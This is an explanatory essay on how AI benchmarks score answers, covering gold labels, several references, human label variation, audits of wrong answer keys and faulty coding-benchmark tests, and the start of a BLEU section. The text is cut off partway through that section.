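# Single-Number Benchmark Scores and the Assumption of One Correct Answer: Scoring Against Several References and Reporting Ranges

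## What a benchmark score assumes about correct answers

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring a computer system's responses. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress over time, and the public usually sees the result as one figure, such as 87%. To calculate that figure, someone must first decide what counts as a correct answer. This is easy in arithmetic, but in translation, summarising, medical advice or the detection of offensive remarks, competent people give different answers, and more than one may be right. These differences raise the question of whether a single score assumes that every question has one correct answer, and what would change if evaluators scored against several acceptable answers or reported a range instead of one number.

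Each question, text or task in a benchmark is an *item*. A *reference* is an answer that an evaluator compares with the system's output to score it. If a benchmark stores exactly one answer as correct for an item, that answer is the *gold label*. Benchmark makers often produce it by combining several people's judgements. A *metric* is the procedure that turns outputs and references into a number, and the *headline score* is the single number people report as a system's result.

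*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to the 1960s, when buyers ran the same program on several computers to decide which one to purchase. From the mid-1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, promoted a common framework for testing speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors worked on the same task with public training data, and a referee scored them all the same way. Researchers who had been getting results twice a year could now test an idea every hour, and a single-number score suited that pace.

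### The usual formula and the choices behind it

Take a benchmark with n items. Write yᵢ for the system's output on item i, rᵢ for the gold label, and m for a match function, which gives a value between 0 and 1 according to how well the two agree. The usual headline score S is the mean of those values:

S = (1/n) × [m(y₁, r₁) + m(y₂, r₂) + … + m(yₙ, rₙ)]

Under *exact match*, m is 1 when the output and gold label are identical and 0 otherwise, so S is the system's accuracy, the share of items it got right. GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school math word problems, uses this metric. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the ability of interest in GSM8K (multi-step mathematical reasoning) from the task (giving short answers to word problems) and the metric (exact match).

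People make three choices before they can compute S. One is which answers to count as correct for each item. The formula uses a single reference answer rᵢ per item, but an evaluator could store a list instead.

Another is the *annotation convention*, a rule that settles how people label, match or combine answers where the task leaves a choice. Annotators who mark the names in a text, for example, need a rule on whether "Dr" is part of "Dr Okafor", though either rule would do. Even physical measurement involves such conventions. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, point out that measuring a person's height requires deciding whether hair and shoes count, and that sitting height may matter more than standing height for a wheelchair user. Conventions also govern how several people's labels become one. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement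 in Evaluation*, describe how benchmark makers normally write instructions aimed at the highest possible agreement, then reconcile the remaining disagreements by hand or aggregate them, for instance by majority vote. The resulting gold label doesn't show how close the vote was.

A benchmark score also depends on how the evaluator combines the results for individual items. A plain mean gives every item the same weight and lets a success on one item make up for a failure on another. An evaluator could instead weight the items differently, report the score for the worst category, or give credit only when the system succeeds on a whole group of related items.

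### Whether one number requires one answer

A single-number score does not require one correct answer per item, and several familiar scoring methods allow more than one. The simplest uses the best match. The evaluator stores a set of references Rᵢ for each item and replaces m(yᵢ, rᵢ) with the largest value of m(yᵢ, r) for any r in that set. An output that agrees perfectly with any one of the references gets full credit, and the mean over items is still one number. Some fields have long supported several references. Basile and colleagues name BLEU, a translation metric from 2002, along with ROUGE for summaries and NDCG for ranking web search results.

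Evaluators often score programming tasks without a reference answer. They run the system's program on a set of tests and set m to 1 if it passes them all, so two programs with no lines in common can both score 1.

A less common method scores an output by its expected agreement with a randomly drawn annotator. If 70% of annotators call a remark offensive and 30% do not, the output "offensive" earns 0.7 and "not offensive" earns 0.3. The average over items is again a single number, but it cannot reach 100% if annotators disagree on any item. On a benchmark with many split items, the best possible score might be 75%.

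A fixed rule can also treat different items differently. *GrowLoop* (2026) describes an evaluation of conversation in which a fixed panel of experts rated every response and were unanimous on only about half. Its designers sorted the cases into a consensus zone and a "divergence zone", where an answer passes if it falls within the range of reasonable human opinion.

Accuracy against one gold label gives 1 to one answer and 0 to everything else, so it treats only one answer as correct, whatever the benchmark's makers think about the item. Sometimes that is appropriate. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, requires every question to have a known, "unambiguous" solution, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Its makers try to make the assumption true by choosing only questions that have one correct answer.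 A reviewer can check each item to see whether they succeeded.

Every single-number score depends on one fixed scoring rule. Someone chose the references, wrote the tests or recruited the annotators, and different choices could give the same outputs a different score. Even a rule that accepts many answers may be only one of several defensible rules.

### Ten items and two systems

A small example shows how much scores can depend on the scoring rule. In each of ten items, a system must copy the name of the person mentioned in a sentence. Eight items have only one acceptable answer. In the other two, the name comes with a title, and the answer is acceptable with or without it. System A gets six of the first eight items right and includes the title in the other two. System B gets seven of the eight right and leaves the title out both times.

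| Scoring rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key includes titles | 8 | 7 |
| Answer key omits titles | 6 | 9 |
| Either answer accepted | 8 | 9 |

The outputs are the same in every row. A beats B by one item when the key includes titles and loses by three when it doesn't. The gap changes by four items although only two are in dispute, because B gains each disputed item that A loses. Adding more items of the same mix would not help. On a thousand items, A and B would score 800 and 700 with titles in the key, and 600 and 900 without them.

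When either answer counts, both systems get full credit on the contested items, so their scores differ only because of the plain ones. Dropping the contested items would give the same ranking here, with scores of 6 and 7 out of eight. But the two policies are not equivalent, because a system that copied out the wrong person's name on a contested item would lose a point under the lenient rule and nothing if the item had been dropped.

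Expected agreement gives yet another result. If p is the share of annotators who include titles, A scores 6 + 2p and B scores 7 + 2(1 − p), or 9 − 2p, so A is ahead only when p is above three quarters. If 60% of annotators include titles, a majority vote produces a key with titles, under which A wins by 8 to 7. Under expected agreement, A gets 7.2 and B gets 7.8. The vote reverses the order of the two systems because it treats a 60% preference as unanimous.

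The numbers in this example were chosen to make the ranking flip. Real benchmarks usually have a smaller share of contested items, but they do have some. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests whether language models repeat common human misconceptions, and it estimates how often people would dispute its answer key. A validator checking the reference answers chose a different label on 7% of the questions. The researchers suspected real disagreement on 3–4% and attributed the rest to the validator's mistakes. They also marked 6% of a human participant's answers as false, and thought that 2% reflected disagreement with the key. They put the overall rate of disagreement at 2–6% and concluded that very small differences between models' scores could come from the evaluation rather than from truthfulness. The estimate is rough because it rests on two people who spent under two minutes on each question, and because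 the people who made the key also judged which objections were mistakes. Even so, a lead of one or two points on such a test is weak evidence that one model is more truthful than another.

### The same answers under a different summary

Even when nobody disputes the answers, a score can depend just as heavily on how the results are summarised. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 prompts that people find easy. One has a picture of coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them (the answer is 4). Another has a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word. The designers used only tasks with text answers that can be graded objectively, so disagreement over references plays little part. They grouped the prompts into 136 families of four close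 variants.

They then summarised the models' attempts in several ways. *Pass@1* is accuracy on single attempts. *Pass@4* counts a task as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeds, so it measures what a model can do at its best. *Pass⁴* requires success on every attempt. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, explains that the strictest figure, *family pass⁴*, counts a family as solved only if the model solves all four variants across repeated attempts. The top five of the 18 models tested reached 96% to 98% on pass@1 and 100% on the family version of pass@4. On family pass⁴ they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the family versions of pass@4 and pass⁴ ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

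Some of that drop occurs because requiring many successes in a row magnifies the effect of a small error rate. If a family has four prompts with four attempts at each, a model that missed 3% of attempts at random would pass all sixteen in only about 61% of families (0.97^16). The leading models did much better than that, so their misses must cluster on particular prompts. Many of those prompts involve pictures, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

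All of these figures are correct, but they suit different users. Someone who can check an answer and try again may care most about pass@4, while a company running a task thousands of times without supervision has more reason to look at family pass⁴. Neither should take 85.8% as the rate at which these models handle everyday questions in general, because every seed prompt had to make at least one of five models fail at least once in four attempts, and reviewers kept only prompts on which a failure would look absurd. This selection helps the benchmark find weak spots but makes it a poor basis for estimating how common they are.

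### Validity

*Validity* is whether a score supports the claim someone makes from it. Jacobs and Wallach brought social scientists' vocabulary for validity into computing, in work on algorithmic fairness. A *construct* is something nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, a teacher's effectiveness or skill at reasoning. An *operationalisation* is the procedure used to measure it. Income can stand in for socioeconomic status, pupils' test results for a teacher's effectiveness, and a benchmark for skill at reasoning.

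Such a procedure can lack *reliability*, meaning that its results change when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience whom a statistical model scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A procedure can also be reliable but lack *validity*. Their example is the software that US health programmes used to select patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that costs reflect needs. But Black patients had had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, and so had cost less, which meant that even accurate cost predictions would select the wrong people. Only 18% of the patients whom one such model selected were Black.

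Their height example shows why repetition reduces only the first kind of failure, random error. Each reading equals the true height plus an error, and if the errors average out to zero, the mean of many readings approaches the true height. But "true height" already means either height with shoes or height without, and more readings can't determine which one the measurer should want. Likewise, adding items to a benchmark reduces the effect of chance but doesn't change the annotation convention behind the gold labels, because that convention is part of the definition of what is being measured.

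Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity, and treat validity as a matter of degree. The aspect most relevant to multiple answers is *content validity*, which is whether a measurement procedure captures the whole construct. It is hard to establish when a construct has several competing meanings, because one procedure is unlikely to capture them all. In some research traditions, researchers must settle on a single meaning before they measure anything. Jacobs and Wallach think this is impractical and require only that researchers state which meaning they have used. By that standard, a benchmark's makers may store one gold label for "offensive" if they explain whose idea of offence it represents, but they may not present the resulting score as accuracy at detecting offensiveness in general.

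Raji and colleagues make a broader criticism, which would hold even if everyone agreed on every answer. They examine ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a suite of English-language tasks, which people have treated as measures of general ability. GLUE's designers informally surveyed colleagues, received 30 proposals, and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing. An average over the eight or nine tasks they kept measures how well a system does on those tasks. When a Microsoft model scored above the human baseline on GLUE's successor in 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI", a far larger claim than such an average can support.

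Raji and colleagues also object to averaging scores across tasks, citing the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff. An accuracy of 80% may be good enough for sorting irises, but someone who plans to eat a mushroom would want at least 99% from the classifier that calls it edible. Because the same percentage can mean different things on different tasks, the average has no clear meaning. Averages can also hide poor results for a minority. Raji and colleagues do not think larger or more varied benchmarks would solve these problems. They prefer narrow tests with a definite use, supplemented by error analysis and separate results for different groups. Their position paper uses two cases to show that people make exaggerated claims based on benchmarks, but it does not show how common this is. Adding references would not prevent such claims, because a suite with ten acceptable answers per item can be used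 to support them as easily as a suite with one.

Basile and colleagues argue against the assumption of one correct answer for two reasons. In many cases more than one answer is correct, and even where only one is, annotators disagree so often that it is hard to tell which. They attribute disagreement to differences between people, to ambiguity in the item, and to circumstances, since the same person may answer differently on another day. Much of this variation involves no mistake, and researchers now call it human label variation. It occurs even in tasks that sound objective, such as tagging parts of speech or deciding which noun a pronoun refers to.

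Other researchers have proposed evaluating only on items that annotators easily agree on. Basile and colleagues reply that this throws information away and hides the real nature of the task. Their objection is strongest when disagreement is part of the job, as in moderating offensive remarks, because a moderator cannot skip the difficult cases. It is weaker when a test checks whether a system can do long division. They object to the gold label rather than the single number, and two of the alternatives they discuss can still produce a single number. One compares a system's probabilities for each label with the proportions of people who chose those labels. The other trains a separate model on each annotator's labels and averages the models' accuracies.

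*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which deals with clinical uses of AI, proposes another alternative to a single score. It recommends reporting how much expert raters agree on each criterion. Wide disagreement may mean that only some of the experts noticed a hazard, and a combined score would hide that.

### How common the practice is

The best evidence on what benchmark makers do comes from the review by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for the machine-learning venues and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

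Exact match was the most common scoring method, used for at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the 445 benchmarks and for all of it in 40.7%. Metrics that allow partial credit appeared in 20.9%, language models acting as judges in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Just over half (53.4%) came with evidence that they measured what their makers said they did, and 35.2% were compared with other benchmarks of similar abilities. Such comparisons are useful because several tests of the same ability should produce scores that rise and fall together, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains.

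The reviewers also found that 78.2% of papers defined the ability they tested, but nearly half of those (47.8%) used a definition that other researchers would contest. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. For subjective labels, Bean and colleagues recommend metrics that reflect the variation between raters, rather than requiring an exact match or reducing the ratings to a single value.

These counts deserve some caution. One reviewer coded most of the papers, and agreement on the 46 that two reviewers coded was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The counts also exclude tests that companies publish on their own, outside the conferences. But the gap between 81.3% for exact match and 16.0% for any statement of uncertainty is far too wide for coding errors to explain.

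Exact match does harm only where an item has a second good answer that the key omits. It is harmless on a multiple-choice question with one defensible option, and 40.0% of the benchmarks used multiple choice for at least some items. Bean and colleagues did not count the items with omitted answers, so the figure for exact match does not show how many benchmarks mark good answers wrong. To find such items, someone has to check a benchmark's questions one at a time.

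## Checking whether each item has one correct answer

A benchmark may have thousands of items, so reviewers usually start with the disputed ones, where annotators disagree with each other or several strong models give answers that differ from the answer key. A dispute is only a reason to check the item. The key may be wrong, the question may have two readings, or the people and models that disagree with the key may be mistaken. The right fix depends on the cause. If a question has two readings and a reviewer just changes the key from one answer to the other, the benchmark will still mark a good answer wrong.

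### Sorting the disputed items

The reviewer should first answer the question without seeing the key or anyone else's answer, since it is easy to talk oneself into an answer one has already seen. If the reviewer's answer differs from the key, the reviewer should first check whether the grading program rejected a correct answer because of its form. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" and marks "$4.00" wrong. In that example, the question and the key are fine, but the program needs to be fixed.

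If the difference is real, the reviewer can work down this table and stop at the first row that fits. If no row fits, the key stays unchanged, and whoever rejected it made a mistake.

| Case | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong key | The stored answer fails on every reasonable reading | Correct the key |
| Difference of convention | The answers have the same content but follow different rules of form | State the rule in the question, or add references |
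| Ambiguous item | Two reasonable readings lead to different answers | Rewrite the question, or add a reference for each reading |
| Vague item | Everyone reads the question the same way, but it sets no clear line | State where the line falls, or keep the distribution of labels |
| Principled difference of view | People understand each other's reasons and still disagree | Keep the distribution of labels |

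Keeping the distribution means storing the share of annotators who chose each label instead of the majority's choice alone.

Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, illustrate ambiguity with the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" Raters must decide whether it is derogatory toward a person or a group. An American may take "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no. A Dutch rater may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Guerdan and colleagues define the *valid response set* as all responses that are correct under at least one reasonable interpretation of the instructions. Here the set is {yes, no}, so the item is *indeterminate*, meaning it has more than one correct response.

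Ordinary scoring gives credit only when a system's response matches the gold label, while Guerdan and colleagues give credit for any response in the valid response set. If the gold label belongs to that set, every response that earns credit under the first rule also earns it under the second, so the gold-label score can only be equal or lower. This argument fails when the gold label is wrong, because a system can then earn credit for an answer outside the set. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulation with randomly generated data, the gold-label score fell further short as the share of indeterminate items grew. They also derive bounds for evaluators who know only roughly how many such items there are.

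If both answers to a yes-or-no question are in the valid response set, every system gets full credit, and the item can't be used to tell which system is better. This is one reason to keep the distribution of labels on such items, at least where the split between labels is informative.

Guerdan and colleagues reserve the word *vague* for instructions that leave unclear where to draw the line. Two raters may agree on what "What an odd little man" means and who is speaking, yet disagree on whether mild mockery is enough to count as derogatory. To tell the cases apart, the reviewer can specify the intended reading and ask again. If the American and the Dutch rater both learn that William is a Packers fan and that a friend is speaking, they will probably agree, which means the item was ambiguous. If raters still split, the reviewer can supply a definition of "derogatory". The question was vague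 if they accept the definition and then agree, but if they reject the definition itself, they hold different views and rewording will not settle the disagreement.

Rating scales are especially prone to vagueness. The fact-checking platform Lenz had five leading models judge 1,000 claims from its users on a five-point scale from true to false. The models disagreed on 63% of the 997 claims for which all five gave usable verdicts. They were unanimous about half the time on verdicts at the ends of the scale, but only about one time in ten on those in between. Part of that gap comes from the scale itself, since a middle verdict has a neighbour on each side, but reviewers should still expect more trouble with items whose answers fall in the middle.

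### Wrong keys

The easiest way to look for wrong answer keys is to find items on which many models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tried this on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects, in a preprint of 1 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 items. On 69 items, all 12 models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key.

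An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already found wrong keys in 34 of the 69 cases. Yue and Vance examined the other 35, found 29 more wrong keys and left six cases unresolved. The key was therefore wrong in all 63 settled cases. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of them. Of the other two, one had no fully correct option, and in the other the experts preferred an option that neither the key nor the models had chosen.

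One question asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. The models were right because GDP measures what a country produces, and the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

The method raises few false alarms on MMLU but misses many wrong keys. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys among the compared items, but the 12 models unanimously contradicted the original key in only 34 of those cases. A reviewer relying on unanimity would therefore have missed the other 51, or 60%. Together the two searches found 114 wrong keys (the 85 plus 29 new ones), about 2.1% of the items. This is a minimum because neither search was complete.

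How much agreement among models can be trusted depends on how well they know the subject. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer, which contradicted the key. Six of the seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. But all 37 models missed the same 160 questions, and most of the keys that models contradict are correct. A question that every model misses may just be hard, so a shared answer that contradicts the key is a better sign of a faulty question than failure alone.

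Agreement among answers is a less reliable clue on expert material. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looked at medical questions on which eight candidate answers all agreed. On three benchmarks, between 13.4% and 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong, and on MedXpertQA, the most difficult benchmark, 79.0% were. "Wrong" here means different from the stored key, so a few of those keys may be incorrect, but bad keys are unlikely to explain most of the 79%.

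Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so their votes are not independent. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) finds that on 134 of the 1,500 items (8.9%) in MMStar, a benchmark of questions about images, all usable answers from three models agreed with each other and disagreed with the answer key. But when two of those models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% when the items were shuffled to make the pairing random. Human reviewers should therefore check the 134 items before anyone changes the key.

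*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) used 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams and checked every question that at most one model had answered correctly against the original exam materials. It found only two wrong keys and corrected them. The other questions it checked were difficult, needed a picture, or referred to another question that the models had not seen.

When a reviewer doubts a unanimous answer, new evidence helps more than another opinion. In *Unanimously Wrong*, instructing a model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous votes. Adding retrieved documents that contradicted the answer overturned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong votes and only 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones.

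### When strong models split

Wrong keys are much rarer among the items on which strong models disagree. The best breakdown comes from *From Small to Large* (2026), which audited the keys of 612 medical exam questions: 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, 107 that all twelve tested models had missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve had solved. The auditor was a model, Claude Opus 5.5. It received the three groups shuffled together, without the models' answers, and had to choose its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then re-examined each of the auditor's 136 complaints, and 125 survived.

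Among the 445 questions that had divided the leading models, 60 complaints survived:

| Fault | Questions |
|---|---|
| Ambiguous or flawed question | 39 |
| Another option equally defensible | 15 |
| Wrong key | 4 |
| Outdated key | 2 |

Correcting the key would have repaired only six of the 60 questions the audit faulted. The other 54 needed a rewrite or a second accepted answer. On MMLU, most of the faulty questions needed only a corrected key. A plausible explanation is that when capable models all give the same answer, the question probably has one correct answer and the key may be wrong, whereas a question that splits them may have several. This is a working rule at best, because the two benchmarks cover different subjects and were tested with different models. The leading models also split on 445 questions, far more than the 60 the audit faulted, so most of the splits reflected an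 error by at least one model.

A difference of convention can also explain why models unanimously disagree with the key. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes six of the 198 questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, on which four models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. In one, the models gave an enthalpy of formation (the energy change when a compound forms) as 1,900 kJ/mol, while the key had 11.44 kJ/g. These are the same quantity for a compound that weighs about 166 grams per mole. The paper counts this as an error shared by the models. But unless the question asked for the energy per gram, both options seem correct, and a reviewer who trusted either the vote or the key would wrongly reject one of them.

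### Variation without error

So far, disputes have mostly pointed to a defect in the question or the answer key, but people can also disagree about an item that has no defect. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for these cases, to distinguish them from errors such as slips of attention. She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the two views cannot both hold.

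Much of the evidence comes from *natural language inference*, a task in which people read one sentence and judge whether a second follows from it. If the first sentence says that a woman is on a beach with her feet in the water, then "she is outside" follows (*entailment*), "she is in her living room" must be false (*contradiction*), and "she has brown hair" could be true or false (*neutral*). Benchmark makers had long treated each item as having one correct answer.

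Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement on this task was just noise. They drew 100 sentence pairs from each of five existing datasets and showed each pair to 50 people, who moved a slider from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). They discarded ratings from people whose answers barely correlated with everyone else's, and rescaled the rest so that a habit of using only the middle of the slider would not count as disagreement. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

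Pavlick and Kwiatkowski reasoned that if a pair has one true answer and people miss it by varying amounts, the ratings should form a single bell curve around that answer. A hard pair would have a wider curve, but still only one. If people hold two distinct opinions, the ratings should form two humps. For each pair, they set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten set-aside ratings. This guards against mistaking random scatter for real humps, because accidental humps would not reappear in new ratings.

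For most pairs, one curve was enough. Where the two models differed, the one with several curves nearly always predicted better. Plank summarises the result as plausible variation in at least 20% of the data. Collecting more ratings or giving people more context did not remove the disagreement. For that part of the data, a majority vote discards a second opinion that another group of raters would also express.

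But a recurring split does not necessarily mean that both answers are correct. A popular misconception would produce a second hump just as reliably, and the *TruthfulQA* benchmark consists of questions that invite such misconceptions. Label counts alone do not show why annotators disagree. If six annotators say yes and four say no, the four may have misread the sentence, the sentence may have two readings, the line between yes and no may be unclear, or the four may hold a different moral view. Unanimous labels do not prove that an item has one correct answer either. Ten American raters might all call "Cheesehead" harmless, and the disagreement would appear only when a Dutch rater joined.

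Annotators' reasons help separate errors from genuine variation. Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected and checked such reasons in two rounds for VariErrNLI, a dataset published in 2024. According to *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), four annotators gave each of about 500 items one or more labels and explained each label in one sentence, which produced 1,933 label-explanation pairs. They then judged whether each explanation, including their own, supported its label. A label counts as an error if the people who gave it no longer accept their own explanations after seeing everyone else's, and as variation if they still do. This rule catches slips well, but it counts a mistake as variation if the annotator still believes it.

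Expert annotators are expensive, and *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models for both rounds. The four Llama and Qwen models generated explanations for practically every label on every item, whereas the human annotators had explained an average of 1.76 of the three labels. A model's ability to argue for an answer is therefore no evidence that the answer is reasonable. In the second round, each model scored its own explanations from 0 to 1, and a label counted as an error if all its explanations fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold to about 0.8 brought the remaining labels closer to those of 100 crowdworkers per item, but higher thresholds also removed good labels.

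The models also gave much higher scores when they were shown one explanation at a time. The larger Llama model's average score fell from 0.85 to 0.65 when it was shown each explanation alongside the others. It is therefore better to show a model the competing answers together when using it to sort disputed items. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so stronger ones may well do better.

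### Tests that reject correct programs

Programming benchmarks can have these problems too, because a test may pass only one particular solution even when there is no stored answer. In SWE-bench, a model receives a description of a fault in real open-source software and must change the code to repair it. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests that came with the original repair. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

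Problems remained even so. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of one particular solution | 49 | 35.5% |
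| Tests check functions that the description never asked for | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

So tests that accept only one solution caused about 60% of the faults. In one such task, the tests import a function named *get_annotation*, which the description does not mention, so a working repair that uses any other name fails immediately. In a task of the second kind, the original programmers had fixed three problems together. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests check for all three.

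The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model without inside knowledge would have struggled to score much above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. A model that has seen the original repair in its training data has an advantage because it can reproduce the name the tests expect. Overly strict tests can therefore end up measuring memory rather than coding ability. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the task did not specify and recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

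OpenAI recommended switching to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). Five engineers per task independently reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The agents could read the surrounding code, which helps distinguish a broken task from a terse one, because a requirement missing from the description may be obvious from the project's conventions.

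Some tests check so little that an incomplete repair passes, a fault that doesn't penalize correct work. The agents judged this the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 of their 200 broken tasks), and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69 of their 249). The remaining 170 to 180 had tests that were too strict, or descriptions that omitted requirements or were misleading. Faros AI's *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first*, a software company's blog post, names excessive strictness as the most frequent fault. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the description calls for a single space but the hidden test requires two.

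*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, used Claude to analyze 100 randomly chosen tasks and found that lenient tests were the most common problem. OpenAI's filter examined failed attempts, among other things, so it was probably better at finding tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work. The post also describes a task with a wrong answer key, where the tests preserve a bug from the original software and a program that follows the requirements fails them. Another auditor reviewed the entire set and estimated that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable. These reviews all found a large share of faulty tasks, but since strict tests lower scores and lenient ones raise them, it is hard to tell whether the published scores are too high or too low.

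### Whether to remove disputed items

Sorting items this way takes a lot of work, and many researchers prefer to delete disputed items. Plank traces the idea back to at least 2008. It works reasonably well for factual questions. When *From Small to Large* dropped its 125 faulty medical questions, all twelve models gained two to three points and their ranking stayed the same, except that two tied models separated. Correcting a wrong answer key is better than deleting the question, because the question can still measure something, but a test of medical knowledge doesn't need questions that doctors can't interpret.

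Deleting flawed questions can also improve a ranking. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checked 12 multiple-choice benchmarks against 19 rules that teachers use for writing exam questions. Discarding the questions that broke the rules changed the order of the models more than discarding random questions would. Rewriting questions instead can introduce new errors, so a rewritten question needs the same check as a new one. MMLU-Pro used a language model to write additional wrong options to make MMLU harder, and some of these turned out to be correct.

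Deleting a question requires identifying a fault in it. On MedXpertQA, the models agreed unanimously on an answer to 29% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were wrong by the key. Deleting every question where the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key would remove about 23% of the test, and most of the deleted questions would probably be hard ones with correct keys. Automatic fault-finders are also not yet reliable enough to decide alone. GPT-5, one of the best judges that Balepur and colleagues tried, matched human verdicts on writing faults 81% of the time, while a judge that never found any fault would have matched them 74% of the time.

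Deleting items on which raters disagree fails for harm and offensiveness, even if the diagnosis behind it is right. Guerdan and colleagues point out that evaluators need to test systems on these tasks, which many people regard as inherently subjective. Suppose that raters agree on 700 of 1,000 remarks and split on the rest. Deleting the other 300 leaves obvious insults and pleasantries, and a moderation system could score 100% on those while handling the difficult remarks badly.

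Rewriting such items to have one correct answer can change what they measure. A benchmark maker could define "derogatory" as containing any word from a fixed list. Every item would then have one correct answer, but Guerdan and colleagues note that the results would be misleading if the list were poor. Adding context to the Cheesehead sentence would also give it one correct answer, but a moderator often has to judge a remark without knowing who said it to whom.

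The remaining option is to keep the distribution of labels, but its value depends on who the raters are. A 90 to 10 split among Americans is weak evidence of how people in the Netherlands will react to a remark. Guerdan and colleagues warn that scoring against such a distribution assumes that the raters resemble the system's eventual users and that their labels are free of error. Plank urges benchmark makers to release each annotator's labels separately, with background information about the annotators where they can do so responsibly, so that others can check both assumptions.

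## Scoring a translation against several references

An evaluator with several references for an item needs a rule for combining the comparisons into one score. Machine translation researchers needed such a rule early. In speech recognition, the speaker said one particular sequence of words, so an evaluator can count the words a system got wrong. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, point out that translation is different because correct translations vary in word choice and phrase order.

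Translations of even short texts vary widely. Thompson (1991), in *Automatic Evaluation of Translation Quality*, collected 44 English translations of short French paragraphs, and no two were identical. He thought nobody had automated the comparison with a standard translation because the range of acceptable translations was too wide for one standard. His solution was to compare each translation with a set of others.

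IBM's BLEU made it common practice to score a translation against several references. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues described it in a research report, *Bleu* (2001), and presented it at a conference the following year. Human judges have to start again with every new version of a system, but an evaluator can pay for reference translations once and reuse them.

### How BLEU works

BLEU measures how many of the word sequences in a system's output also occur in the references. A sequence of n consecutive words is an *n-gram*, and BLEU normally uses n-grams of one to four words.

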